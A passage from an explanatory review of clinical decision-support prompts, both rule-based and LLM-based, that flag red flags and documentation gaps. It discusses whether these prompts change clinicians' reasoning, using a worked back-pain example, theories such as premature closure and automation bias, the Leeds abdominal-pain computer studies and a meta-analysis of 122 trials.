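# Clinical prompts for red flags and documentation gaps: do they change how clinicians reason?

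## What the prompts do, and what would count as a change in reasoning

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. Most of it now runs inside the electronic medical record, and much of it works through prompts, which are messages that ask the clinician a question, point to something missing or urge a second look. Some prompts concern a red flag, which is a symptom, sign or result that suggests serious illness. Others concern a documentation gap, which is information missing from the record that a guideline or a good note would include, whether or not the clinician obtained it. Older systems look for both with fixed rules. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, to check the note as the clinician types.

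A clinician can clear such a prompt by typing a few words, or can go back to the patient, ask something new and revise the diagnosis. Both responses can leave almost the same trace in the record, so the effect of prompts on reasoning is hard to study.

### One visit, three kinds of software

Take an invented visit. A 44-year-old man sees a general practitioner (GP) about his back, and she writes:

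> Low back pain 10 days, began after lifting. Spreads to left leg. Lumbar muscles tender, moves stiffly. Impression: mechanical back pain. Plan: ibuprofen, keep active, review in two weeks.

The note doesn't mention bladder function, leg weakness, fever or past cancer. New trouble passing urine, or severe or worsening weakness in both legs, can mean cauda equina syndrome, compression of the nerves in the lower spinal canal. The condition is very rare, at 1 to 3 per 100,000 people according to the *National Suspected Cauda Equina Syndrome (CES) Pathway* (2023) from GIRFT, an NHS England improvement programme. Delay can cause permanent loss of bladder, bowel and sexual function and of the use of the legs. If one of these symptoms began within the past two weeks, the GP should send the patient to hospital at once, and the hospital should scan him within four hours of the request. NHS Scotland's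 *Serious lumbar spine conditions* lists fever as a red flag for spinal infection and past cancer as a red flag for a tumour that has spread to the spine.

None of this means that the man is ill. Red flags raise suspicion but do not diagnose, as Storari, Piai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care*. The GP may also have asked questions that the note does not record. In coding back pain records, *Adherence to spinal imaging guidelines and utilization of lumbar spine diagnostic imaging* used separate categories for red flags that the clinician had recorded as absent and red flags that the record did not mention. The four gaps in the GP's note all belong in the second category.

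A fixed rule works on codes and structured fields. For this visit, it might show a message if the diagnosis code is low back pain and the bladder field is empty. Real reminders of this type are short. In the trial *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare*, clinicians saw lines such as "Type 2 diabetes—time for nephropathy screening", with a fuller explanation when they moved the cursor over them. The back pain equivalent would be "Low back pain: bladder function not recorded". A rule can also combine facts from different years. If another clinic had coded a kidney cancer in 2018, the screen could show "Back pain in a patient with past cancer". A simple rule like this cannot read free text, so if the GP had typed "passing urine fine" in the notes, the bladder field would still be empty and the message would still appear.

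A mandatory template field acts earlier, by shaping the note. Moore, Okamuro and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Primary Care Tools for Incontinence MAnagement (OPTIMA)*, describe note templates as pre-formatted notes with text and placeholders that prompt the clinician to record and address key information. Here the GP would see four lines, for bladder, leg strength, fever and past cancer, each with a box for "normal", "abnormal" or "not asked", and she could not sign the note until she had filled them in. Small design choices matter a lot. If the template has no "not asked" option, a hurried clinician who hasn't asked a question cannot fill in that line honestly, and if "normal" is already ticked, she can complete the note with no effort.

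An LLM checker reads the sentences. It can pick up "passing urine fine" wherever the GP typed it, and it can connect the pain in the left leg with the missing test of leg strength. AI Consult, the checker in the medical record of the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, returns a colour for severity, a reason and a suggested action, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe. A message in that form might read: "Yellow. Back pain spreading to the leg, with no mention of bladder function, leg strength, fever or past cancer. Ask about each and test power in both legs before settling on mechanical back pain." (The tool's most severe message is a red alert. That is a grade of message, and a patient can have a red flag without one.)

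Prompts also vary in how they are delivered. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, distinguish "push" systems, which show the whole message automatically, from "pull" systems, which require the clinician to click for it. An interruptive alert blocks all other work on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, and some systems also require her to record a reason for her decision.

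### Four kinds of message

There are several ways to sort these messages. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support System Functionality by Leveraging Specific Human-Computer Interaction Elements* divides them by urgency, into alerts that need attention at once and reminders that keep a task from slipping. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* has a list of functions that runs from alerting and critiquing to diagnosing and managing. For a question about reasoning, it is more useful to sort them by how much thinking the message leaves to the clinician:

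- A reminder to record: "Bladder function not recorded."
- A question to ask the patient: "Has he had any new difficulty passing urine, or numbness around the genitals or back passage?"
- A warning of possible serious illness: "Back pain with new urinary symptoms. Possible cauda equina syndrome."
- A recommended diagnosis or treatment: "Refer now for emergency MRI."

The GP can satisfy the reminder without consulting the patient. The question needs an answer from the patient, although she could type one without asking him. A warning should be based on a finding, and the note contains none, so a system that warned of cauda equina syndrome here would also do so for every back pain note in the clinic with this little detail. A recommendation goes furthest because it gives her a conclusion to accept or reject.

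Real messages can fit more than one of these categories. GIRFT asks clinicians who make an emergency referral to record the patient's own account of sensation around the anus. This is worded as an instruction to document, but following it honestly requires asking the patient.

### Five levels of effect

Suppose the clinic switches a prompt on. Its effect could show up in five places.

| Level | What changes | In the back pain visit | Where a researcher could look |
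|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The record | "No red flags" appears in the note | The note |
| 2 | What the clinician asks or examines | The GP asks about passing urine and tests power in both legs | An observer, an audio recording, or an actor who plays the patient |
| 3 | The diagnosis or plan | She sends him for an emergency scan | Diagnosis codes, orders and referrals |
| 4 | The patient's health | He keeps bladder control that he would have lost | Follow-up calls, later hospital records |
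| 5 | What the clinician does unprompted | She asks the next patient with back pain the same questions, with no message on the screen | Visits after the clinic has withdrawn the prompt |

Level one can easily happen without level two, as the back pain visit shows. The reminder appears as the GP is closing the note and the man is putting on his coat. She types "no red flags", the message clears, and the record now meets the standard. She may have asked all four questions ten minutes earlier, asked only one, judged from the way he walked in that he was well, or asked nothing. A reviewer who reads the note cannot tell which happened and will credit her with asking all four.

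In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) studied emergency doctors' notes, some of which used a blanket phrase declaring all other systems negative. They counted each such phrase as a claim to have covered fourteen body systems, then compared the notes with audio recordings of the questions and observers' checklists of the physical examination. This is about the only way to see level two directly, and it is expensive. Researchers who rely on the record instead need to know how accurately it reflects behaviour. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* collects studies that measure this by sensitivity, the share of actions performed that also appear in the record, and specificity, the share of actions not performed that the record correctly leaves out. Specificity falls when a clinician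 writes "no red flags" without having asked the questions.

A message from AI Consult illustrates why a change in a clinician's note may not show a change in reasoning. A clinician had written up a ten-month-old with loose stools but left out how often they came. AI Consult prompted the clinician to "document the frequency and quantity of loose stools", and the final note included the frequency. Korom and colleagues present this as help in seeking missing history, which it may well have been. But the finished note would be the same whether the clinician went back and asked the mother or just typed something she had already said.

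The mismatch also runs the other way. Bremner (2021), in *Cauda equina and two versions of events*, recounts a negligence claim against a GP who had examined a woman with a history of cauda equina syndrome but had recorded neither the examination nor the absence of red flags. The patient said she had not been examined. The claim collapsed only days before trial, after the defence traced a former medical student who remembered being in the room. Bremner thinks a fuller note would probably have prevented the claim, so a prompt during the consultation would have been worth having even though it would have changed only level one. The same GP had ticked a "red flag" box on the scan request to speed up the scan although, by her own account, the patient had no red flags that day.

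An effect can skip levels, as when a warning moves a clinician straight to a referral without a single new question. The levels also differ in how well they show a change in reasoning. Level two is the most direct sign, because the clinician has looked for information she would otherwise have left out, though she can also read four questions off a screen and pay little attention to the answers. Level three is harder to interpret. The GP may order a scan because the man tells her that his urine is slow to start, which is reasoning from new evidence, or because the message recommended one, in which case her own judgement may have played no part. The second case can involve automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Level four matters most to the patient but is weak evidence of how the clinician reasoned, because obeying a good message helps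 him as much as understanding it. Level five is the best evidence of a lasting change in how she thinks, but someone has to take the prompt away and keep watching to see it.

Many trials report a "process of care", usually the share of patients who received what the prompt recommends. Kwan and colleagues count documentation as a process, alongside prescribing and test ordering, so an improved process can be a change at level one or level three. They separate processes from clinical outcomes because the immediate aim of a prompt is to change what clinicians do, and the benefit to patients depends on how closely the process is connected to the outcome.

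### How the studies measure an effect

In a randomised trial, clinicians or patients are assigned by chance to a group that gets the prompts or a control group that does not. The control group usually carries on with ordinary care. Any other differences between the groups, such as how ill the patients are or how careful the clinicians are, should be due only to luck.

A trial's control group may also receive the prompt. In the OPTIMA trial of care for urinary incontinence, Moore and colleagues give clinicians in both groups an electronic alert when a patient has screened positive. The intervention group also gets teaching, note templates, order sets and specialist help. A difference between the groups would therefore be evidence about that whole package, not about the alert.

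OPTIMA is also a cluster-randomised trial. It randomly assigns whole offices, with a target of 24 in each group, and all participating clinicians in an office follow its assignment. The trial randomises offices because, if the software showed prompts for every other patient, the GP in the back pain visit might learn the four questions from one man's visit and ask them of the next patient, who was supposed to be a control.

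Suppose GPs fail to ask about bladder function in 40 of every 100 back pain visits without the prompt, and in 30 of every 100 with it. The absolute reduction is 10 percentage points. The relative risk is 30/40, or 0.75, so the relative risk reduction is 25%. The odds of failure are the number of visits with the failure divided by the number without it, so the odds ratio is (30/70)/(40/60), or 0.64. These figures all describe the same result, but a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a relative risk will overestimate the effect. A fall from 4 failures to 3 in every 1,000 visits would also be a 25% relative reduction, but an absolute reduction of only 0.1 percentage points. Trial reports should give both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes, according to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 explanation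 and elaboration*).

A confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. With 100 visits in each group, the interval around the 10-point reduction runs from a 3-point increase in failures to a 23-point reduction, so the trial could not rule out that the prompt has no effect. With 1,000 visits in each group, the interval narrows to a reduction of 6 to 14 points.

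Clustering widens the interval again, because visits to the same clinician resemble one another and each extra visit adds less information. A trial that ignores clustering will report too narrow an interval. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of visits per cluster and the ICC, or intraclass correlation coefficient, measures how alike visits within a cluster are. If the 1,000 visits in each group came from 50 clinicians with 20 visits each, and the ICC were 0.05, the design effect would be 1.95. The interval would be wider by a factor of √1.95, or about 1.4, and would run from 4 to 16 points.

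In blinded rating, the doctors who judge a GP's work score each visit without knowing whether she had the prompt, though the GP herself can see it on her screen. This stops the raters from favouring the new tool, but if they have only the note, blinding doesn't help them judge what the note leaves out. Given two identical back pain visits, one with a bare note and one where a prompt led the GP to add "no red flags", a blinded rater may well score the second as better clinical work.

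## Why a prompt might sharpen or weaken clinical reasoning

In the back pain visit, the GP hears early on that the pain began after lifting, and everything after that seems to fit a mechanical cause. Physicians often reach a first diagnosis by matching the patient to a pattern they remember, and for routine problems this usually works. In theory, a prompt could help mostly when the first diagnosis is wrong, and could do harm if the clinician leaves work to the software that they would otherwise have done themselves.

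### Settling too early

*Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes premature closure as the tendency to accept a diagnosis without enough information. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* summarises an analysis of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, in which Graber and colleagues found that cognitive errors played a part in about three quarters and that premature closure was the most common cognitive error. But they reviewed known errors, and a reviewer who already knows the right diagnosis can easily conclude that the doctor stopped too soon.

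Experiments avoid that problem. In the simulator trial *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, participants given a diagnosis before seeing the patient asked fewer questions, whether or not the diagnosis was correct, and rarely probed it. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, students spent less time on a case only when misleading information came early. The paper attributes premature closure to misplaced confidence in an early hypothesis and cites lack of knowledge as one reason people are susceptible.

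If that is right, a prompt should help by giving the GP a specific reason to keep looking, such as the link between bladder trouble and cauda equina syndrome. A general question like "Have you considered other diagnoses?" should help much less. This fits what Mamede and Schmidt (2023) report in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, that checklists about medical content appear to help, while those about the reasoning process have shown little effect. Timing should matter as well, because a question that appears while the man is still describing his pain can lead the GP to ask him more, whereas at sign-off the GP would have to go back to a history they had already finished taking.

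The simulator result is also evidence against prompts that name a disease, because they give the GP a diagnosis she did not work out herself. If such a prompt has the same effect as the diagnoses in the trial, she will ask fewer questions, even when the prompt is correct.

### Reminding the clinician of what she already knows

A prompt may also work just by reminding a clinician of a condition. The GP knows about cauda equina syndrome, but it is so rare that she may not think of it unprompted.

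Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 intensive care doctors in specialist training to think aloud about patients with sepsis, with and without various AI displays. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered starting a diuretic and nine started one. Only one of the six who worked without AI considered it. The numbers are small, but mentioning diuretics seemed to be enough to make doctors consider them, however the display described their merits. A cue could presumably lead doctors to consider a poor treatment just as easily.

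For another patient, a display flagged a history of heart valve disease as unusual. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag spent extra time working out how well her heart was functioning. They decided that the old problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the flag implied. Checking made them more confident in a bolder plan.

### Making the clinician think it through

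Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must think before accepting its answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) summarizes experiments in which such designs slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance. Participants also liked these designs least.

A more recent study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. In it, 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI system that became less and less reliable. Half of them answered before seeing the system's answer, and the other half saw it first. Answering first did not improve results overall, and in the last block, where the system was always wrong,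 that group got 52% right, against 65% in the other group. Their own first answers had stayed about as accurate as before, so they must have abandoned some correct ones. A checker that comments on a finished note also comes after the GP's own judgement, for example once they have typed "mechanical back pain", and it may be no better at protecting a correct one.

In deliberate reflection, the clinician writes down a diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected if it were correct but are absent. She then repeats these steps for an alternative diagnosis and ranks the candidates.

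Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, found that reflection helped with complex cases and made no difference to simple ones. In a later experiment that Mamede and Schmidt describe, reflection raised the accuracy of doctors in training on complex cases by more than 35%, but again didn't help on simple ones. Medical students benefited on the simple cases, but on the complex ones they did worse than when they answered straight away. The likely explanation is that reflection only helps people retrieve knowledge they already have.

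Ilgen and colleagues found no benefit from the method in a study of almost 400 clinicians. Mamede and Schmidt reply that those participants had to list three diagnoses at the outset, which left little room for new ideas to emerge from the evidence. That may be so, but they also cite a study in which simply going through the case a second time helped as much, so the benefit may not come from the structured steps.

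A bigger problem for prompts is that the tests used written cases containing everything needed for the diagnosis. If such a case doesn't mention bladder trouble, the reader can assume there is none. But the GP's note may leave it out only because she didn't ask. Listing the missing findings will help her only if it leads her to go back to the patient.

### Machines that question instead of answering

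Miller imagines an adviser called Bluster, who always tells you which decision is right and then defends it, and another called Prudence, who asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks decision support should be more like Prudence, and calls this "evaluative AI". In the back pain visit, the GP would suggest mechanical pain, and the tool would list the evidence for it, the lifting and the tender muscles, along with anything that fits badly. She could then ask for the evidence for and against a trapped nerve. The tool would not necessarily recommend either diagnosis.

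In support, Miller cites Rudolph's study of anaesthesiology residents. The residents who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The residents who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) propose a second system that would challenge a clinician's decision by asking about the weakest evidence for it, the strongest evidence for an alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation. They illustrate the need with a 40-year-old man whose back pain spread to both legs when he walked and eased when he rested. A decision tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a pain programme. A physiotherapist there suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal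 canal. A scan confirmed it, and surgery relieved his symptoms.

Software might have prompted the physiotherapist's question. But this is a single case, described after the outcome was known, and software that suggested an alternative for every patient would often suggest a wrong one. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) have since set out the kinds of question such software could show, but they have not yet tested them.

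The early evidence on evaluative AI is mixed. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards the New XAI* that people made more accurate decisions when given evidence than when given recommendations, but with slightly more under-reliance (ignoring correct machine advice). Fischer and colleagues cite a study of physicians in which evidence for and against did little to improve accuracy. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions that leave time to explore, so it is poorly suited to a short consultation about back pain.

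### How a prompt could do harm

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice from a machine, as when the GP sends a healthy man for an emergency scan because of an on-screen prompt. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the GP sees no prompt about leg strength, doesn't test it, and sends home a man whose legs are getting weaker.

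Offloading, in which the clinician leaves the search for problems to the software, is likely to cause omission errors. Schlicker and colleagues quote a description of automation bias as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". Some offloading is reasonable, since a GP has limited attention and could give the patient the attention she saves. Offloading does harm when the tool misses problems she would have found.

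The explanations that LLM checkers write may encourage offloading. In a study outside medicine, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. The crowdworkers used the underlying evidence less often when the system also gave a prose explanation, but they went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed poor.

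Box-ticking, as when the GP typed "no red flags" to clear the reminder, doesn't require trust in the machine. Haselager and colleagues worry that clinicians will similarly give recommendations "stamps of approval" without genuine reflection.

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians pay less attention to alerts because they are frequent or often wrong. According to Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, clinicians frequently complain that predictive systems flag patients who are irrelevant or whom they already know about. Clinicians who stop reading alerts also miss the correct ones, which leads to under-reliance.

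### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and a clinician working alone finds 7 of them. A tool flags 6 of the 10 and 99 of the other 990, so 6 of its 105 alerts (5.7%) are correct.

If a clinician misses 30% of the seriously ill patients and the tool independently misses 40%, together they miss 12% (0.3 × 0.4), so on average they find 8.8 of the 10. But if she looks for serious illness only in the patients the tool flags, she finds an average of 6, even if she recognizes every ill patient it flags. Without the tool, she would find 7.

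Most clinicians will be somewhere in between. Let *h* be the share of alerts she acts on, and *s* the share of unflagged patients for whom she still makes her usual search. When she ignores an alert, she falls back on her own judgement, which finds 7 in 10. The expected number of ill patients found is then:

6*h* + 0.7 × 6(1 − *h*) + 0.7 × 4*s* = 4.2 + 1.8*h* + 2.8*s*

| | Searches in all unflagged patients | Searches in half | Searches in none |
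|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every alert | 8.8 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Acts on half | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Acts on none | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

A clinician who ignores alerts loses their benefit, but this does no harm as long as she keeps searching for problems herself. If she also searches less, she misses some of what her own search would have found. A clinician who acts on every alert does better with alerts than without them if she still does her own search in at least 36% of unflagged patients. If she acts on only half the alerts, that minimum rises to 68%.

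Experience with this tool would teach a clinician the wrong habits. She would find that 94% of its alerts are false and that 891 of the 895 patients it doesn't flag (99.6%) have no serious illness, mainly because serious illness is rare. If she learned from this to ignore the alerts and to feel reassured when there wasn't one, she would end up in the bottom right corner of the table.

The example assumes that acting on an alert always uncovers the illness and that the clinician ignores alerts at random. If she could tell which alerts were false, she could ignore those without missing any cases. The count also leaves out the harm and expense of investigating 99 people who do not have the illness.

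The most doubtful assumption is that the tool's misses are independent of the clinician's. If all 6 patients the tool catches are among the 7 she would have found anyway, the total stays at 7, even if she still searches fully. If the 6 include all 3 patients she misses, the total rises to 10. A tool that reads only her note depends on what she asked and wrote down, so it may well miss many of the same patients.

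### What each theory predicts

Many experiments on decision support measure reliance, usually as how often people accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that reliance is a poor test of these tools, as are trust, acceptance and performance on the machine's own task. Clinicians can accept only part of a suggestion. The tool may have a different role in the clinic than in the study, for example by appearing only after the clinician has placed an order. Its task may be a small part of the clinician's, so even a wrong diagnosis from the tool could prompt a useful test or an early follow-up. Clinicians may also use the tool in unexpected ways, such as to help explain a decision to the patient.

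The objection is especially strong for prompts that ask questions, because they give the GP no answer to accept. If she asks about bladder function, learns that it is normal and keeps her diagnosis, a study that measures only changes in diagnosis will show no effect from the prompt. Reliance still seems the right measure for commission errors, where what matters is whether she followed a wrong message. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues also want to keep such measures, but call for using them in more realistic studies.

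The theories predict different patterns of behaviour:

| Theory | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Premature closure | Prompts lead to more questions, mainly when the early clues mislead and the message comes before the clinician has settled |
| Cueing | Clinicians consider whatever the message mentions, including bad ideas |
| Cognitive forcing | Clinicians who answer first keep more of their correct answers when the tool is wrong |
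| Deliberate reflection | Accuracy improves on hard cases if the clinician has the knowledge, and not on routine ones |
| Evaluative AI and reflection machines | Clinicians test their own diagnosis more and follow fewer wrong suggestions, but take longer |
| Commission errors | Clinicians do worse than they would unaided when the tool's message is wrong |
| Offloading and omission errors | Clinicians ask less and miss more when the tool is silent |
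| Box-ticking | Notes become fuller, while recordings of the visits show no new questions |
| Alert fatigue | Responses decline over time, to right alerts as well as wrong ones |

Several of these effects can happen at once and cancel out. In the worked example, a clinician who acts on every alert but searches in only 36% of unflagged patients finds 7 ill patients, the same as with no tool. A trial that counted only the total would show no effect, although the tool had helped some patients and harmed others. To separate the help from the harm, researchers would need to know which control patients the tool would have flagged. They can find out by running the tool in shadow mode for the control group, logging its output without showing it to the clinician.

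## Trials of reminders, forms and templates built into the record

Most of the evidence on prompts comes from systems with fixed rules. Researchers have tested these systems in more than a hundred controlled trials, usually measuring whether clinicians recorded, ordered or prescribed something (level one or level three). A smaller, older group of studies measured whether doctors got the diagnosis right. Those studies are more relevant to reasoning, but their designs are weaker.

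### Abdominal pain and the Leeds computer

Sudden abdominal pain can be a sign of appendicitis, which needs an operation soon, or it can have no identifiable cause and go away by itself. The first hospital doctor to see the patient is often one of the least experienced. In the early 1970s, a team in Leeds built a program to help doctors diagnose such pain. It used Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

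Suppose that 30 of every 100 such patients have appendicitis and 70 have non-specific pain, and that the pain has moved to the lower right side in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. That makes 18 patients with appendicitis and 7 without it, so a patient with this symptom has a 72% chance of appendicitis (18/25). If the patient also has a sign found in 70% of appendicitis patients and 20% of the others, the figures become 12.6 and 1.4, and the chance rises to 90%. The program did the same for several diseases and many findings at once. This calculation assumes that the findings are independent of one another within each disease, which is often untrue. A doctor also had to fill in a structured form about the history and examination before the program could calculate the probabilities.

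In an early test, the program was right in 91.8% of cases. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) cites this as the best result for methods of this kind. The doctors in that test did not see the program's answers, so the test did not measure whether seeing them would help the doctors do better.

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) gave the system to more than 250 working doctors at eight hospitals, in a study of 16,737 patients. The program now drew on records of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries. The first doctor's diagnosis matched the discharge diagnosis in 45.6% of patients before the system arrived and in 65.3% afterwards. Some of this gain came from doctors leaving the diagnosis blank less often, because a blank counted as an error. But firm, wrong diagnoses also fell,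 from 44.0% to 31.3%.

Patients seem to have benefited too. Among those with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery fell from 313 to 174 a year. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

These are large effects at levels three and four. But most of the comparison is between an earlier period and a later one, so the measured effect of the computer would include anything else that improved in those hospitals. Doctors may also take more care when they know that someone is checking their diagnoses. Adams and colleagues found that the patients in the two periods were similar in age, sex and diagnosis, which addresses only part of the problem.

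### Was it the form or the computer?

A doctor who fills in the form as intended has to ask every question on it, with or without the computer. Sutton's review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), which was scathing about the quality of the studies, argued that much of the improvement came from structured data collection and some from feedback to doctors on their results. On this view, future work should concentrate on structured data collection and feedback rather than on the computer.

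Adams and colleagues had tried to separate the effects of the form, the computer and personal feedback. In four of their hospitals, they divided 112 doctors into groups that received different combinations. First diagnoses were right in 45.7% of cases at baseline, 56.7% with the form alone and 64.8% with the form and the computer. With all three, every hospital averaged 68% or more. The form alone added 11 points and the computer about 8 more, and their contributions were also about equal in a regression analysis. These figures support Sutton's view that the form accounted for much of the improvement, but they suggest that the computer contributed substantially too. They are not strong evidence for either effect, because Adams and colleagues do not describe randomly allocating doctors to the groups.

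Evidence is mixed on whether the computer's diagnoses were accurate enough to help doctors. In the eight hospitals, its first choice matched the final diagnosis in 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it, a higher rate than junior doctors achieved without it. Results elsewhere were worse. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in abdominal pain. That goes a little too far, because a less accurate program can still help a doctor if its mistakes differ from the doctor's.

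Three other studies tested a structured form without the computer's advice. In *Acute abdominal pain*, Lawrence and Clifford (1987) compared junior doctors with and without the history sheets. Laurell and colleagues introduced a detailed schedule at a Swedish district hospital. In *Does a Structured Data Collection Form Improve The Accuracy of Diagnosis*, Makanga, Wasike and Saidi (2013) did something similar at a private hospital in Nairobi.

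| Study | Patients | First diagnosis correct without the form | With the form alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Part of a study of 16,737 | 45.7% | 56.7% |
| Lawrence and Clifford | 135 | 51% | 69% |
| Laurell and colleagues | 3,863 | 58% | 54% |
| Makanga and colleagues | 125 | 58% | 43% |

The two small studies gave imprecise estimates in opposite directions. A rough 95% interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a gain of 34 for Lawrence and Clifford, and from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 2 for Makanga and colleagues. The Nairobi comparison may also be biased against the form. The researchers excluded 30% of patients from the first period and 11% from the second because the doctors had not written down a first diagnosis or nobody had established the final one. If the doctors tended to leave out the diagnosis when they were unsure, these exclusions would make the first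 period look better than it was.

The Swedish result is harder to dismiss because it draws on thousands of patients whose records the researchers followed for at least a year. But doctors were already registering their first diagnosis in the baseline year, and Laurell and colleagues think this alone may have improved their diagnoses. Accuracy then rose from 51% in 1997 to 57% in 2000, although the doctors received no feedback or teaching.

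The results may differ partly because of how clinicians used the form in Nairobi. Makanga and colleagues noticed that clinicians sometimes took the history in their usual way and filled in the form afterwards, and six of the twelve they later questioned did not fully understand how to use it. Filling in the form afterwards changes the record (level one) but not the questions the clinician asks. In the British hospitals, the form came with project staff, feedback and senior surgeons who wanted it to work. Adams and colleagues thought this package had created a climate that motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work properly. None of these researchers observed the history-taking itself, so they did not measure level two, where a form of questions ought to have its main effect.

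A later study, *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991), followed 12,506 patients at two hospitals and gives a hint about level five. The form with computer advice again did better than the form alone. But the form with a computer teaching package did at least as well as the form with advice, even though those doctors had no computer advice on their patients. They apparently applied what they had learned. They still had the form, so this is not quite a test of what doctors do unprompted. Lawrence and Clifford's other result fits this explanation less well. Students in their first clinical year, with no surgical training, were right 69.5% of the time when they used the computer, the same as the doctors with the form, and it seems unlikely that the students had become good diagnosticians.

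*Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England tried the system in 1987 and only two were still using it routinely after 12 months. Even in the eight-hospital study, doctors operated the computer themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where the researchers had encouraged them to, and a research assistant did it in another 29.6%. Nearly a third of the doctors who answered a survey said the system took too much time when they were busy.

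### The average gain across 122 trials

Once hospitals had electronic records, researchers could build prompts into the software clinicians already had open and randomise who saw them. Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials of this kind, covering about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. They excluded trials of systems separate from the record, such as the Leeds system, and required a control group treated over the same period.

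On average, the prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group 39.4% of patients received it, so a typical prompt would raise that to about 45%. Documentation improved by 7.1 points, test ordering by 6.8 and prescribing by 4.4. These differences are consistent with clinicians finding it easier to fill a gap in the record than to change a treatment, but the intervals overlap and each figure comes from a different set of trials.

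Thirty of the trials also reported a yes-or-no clinical endpoint, such as whether the patient reached a blood pressure target or had a blood clot. The median improvement in these endpoints was 0.3 points, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. The prompts may still have been useful. If 5.8 more patients in every 100 receive a treatment, and one in 20 of them reaches a target because of it, the endpoint will improve by 0.3 points, which most single trials are too small to detect. However, a good result at level one or three does not reliably predict the result at level four.

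The average also hides a great deal. In a quarter of the trials the improvement was between 10 and 62 points. Kwan and colleagues put I², the share of the variation between trials that chance does not explain, at 76%, and they looked for features that might account for it:

| Feature of the prompt or trial | Extra improvement, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Trial in children's medicine | 14.7 (8.4 to 21.0) |
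| Clinician must acknowledge it and give a reason for not complying | 4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) |
| Clinician can carry out the action from the prompt | 4.4 (0.9 to 7.9) |
| Fewer patients than the median trial | 3.7 (0.2 to 7.3) |
| Low adherence to begin with | 3.3 (−0.2 to 6.9) |
| Interruptive | 3.2 (−0.4 to 6.7) |
| Designers considered alert fatigue | 1.7 (−3.5 to 6.8) |
| Makes a recommendation for care | 0 (−4.4 to 4.5) |

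Only nine of the trials were in children's medicine, so the largest effect in the table rests on few studies. Small trials may show larger gains partly because those with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Kwan and colleagues also tested 18 features of the prompts themselves, and about one would look significant by chance. When they put the strongest predictors into a single model, children's medicine and low initial adherence remained predictors, but the unexplained variation hardly changed. They concluded that even after more than a hundred trials, nobody can predict which prompts will work well.

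Two rows bear on reasoning. Having to give a reason may make clinicians stop and think, or it may just make compliance the quickest way to clear the screen. The trials cannot show which. More surprisingly, the last row shows that prompts that recommended an action did no better than prompts that did not. This is mildly encouraging for messages phrased as questions, although only 24 trials tested a prompt without a recommendation.

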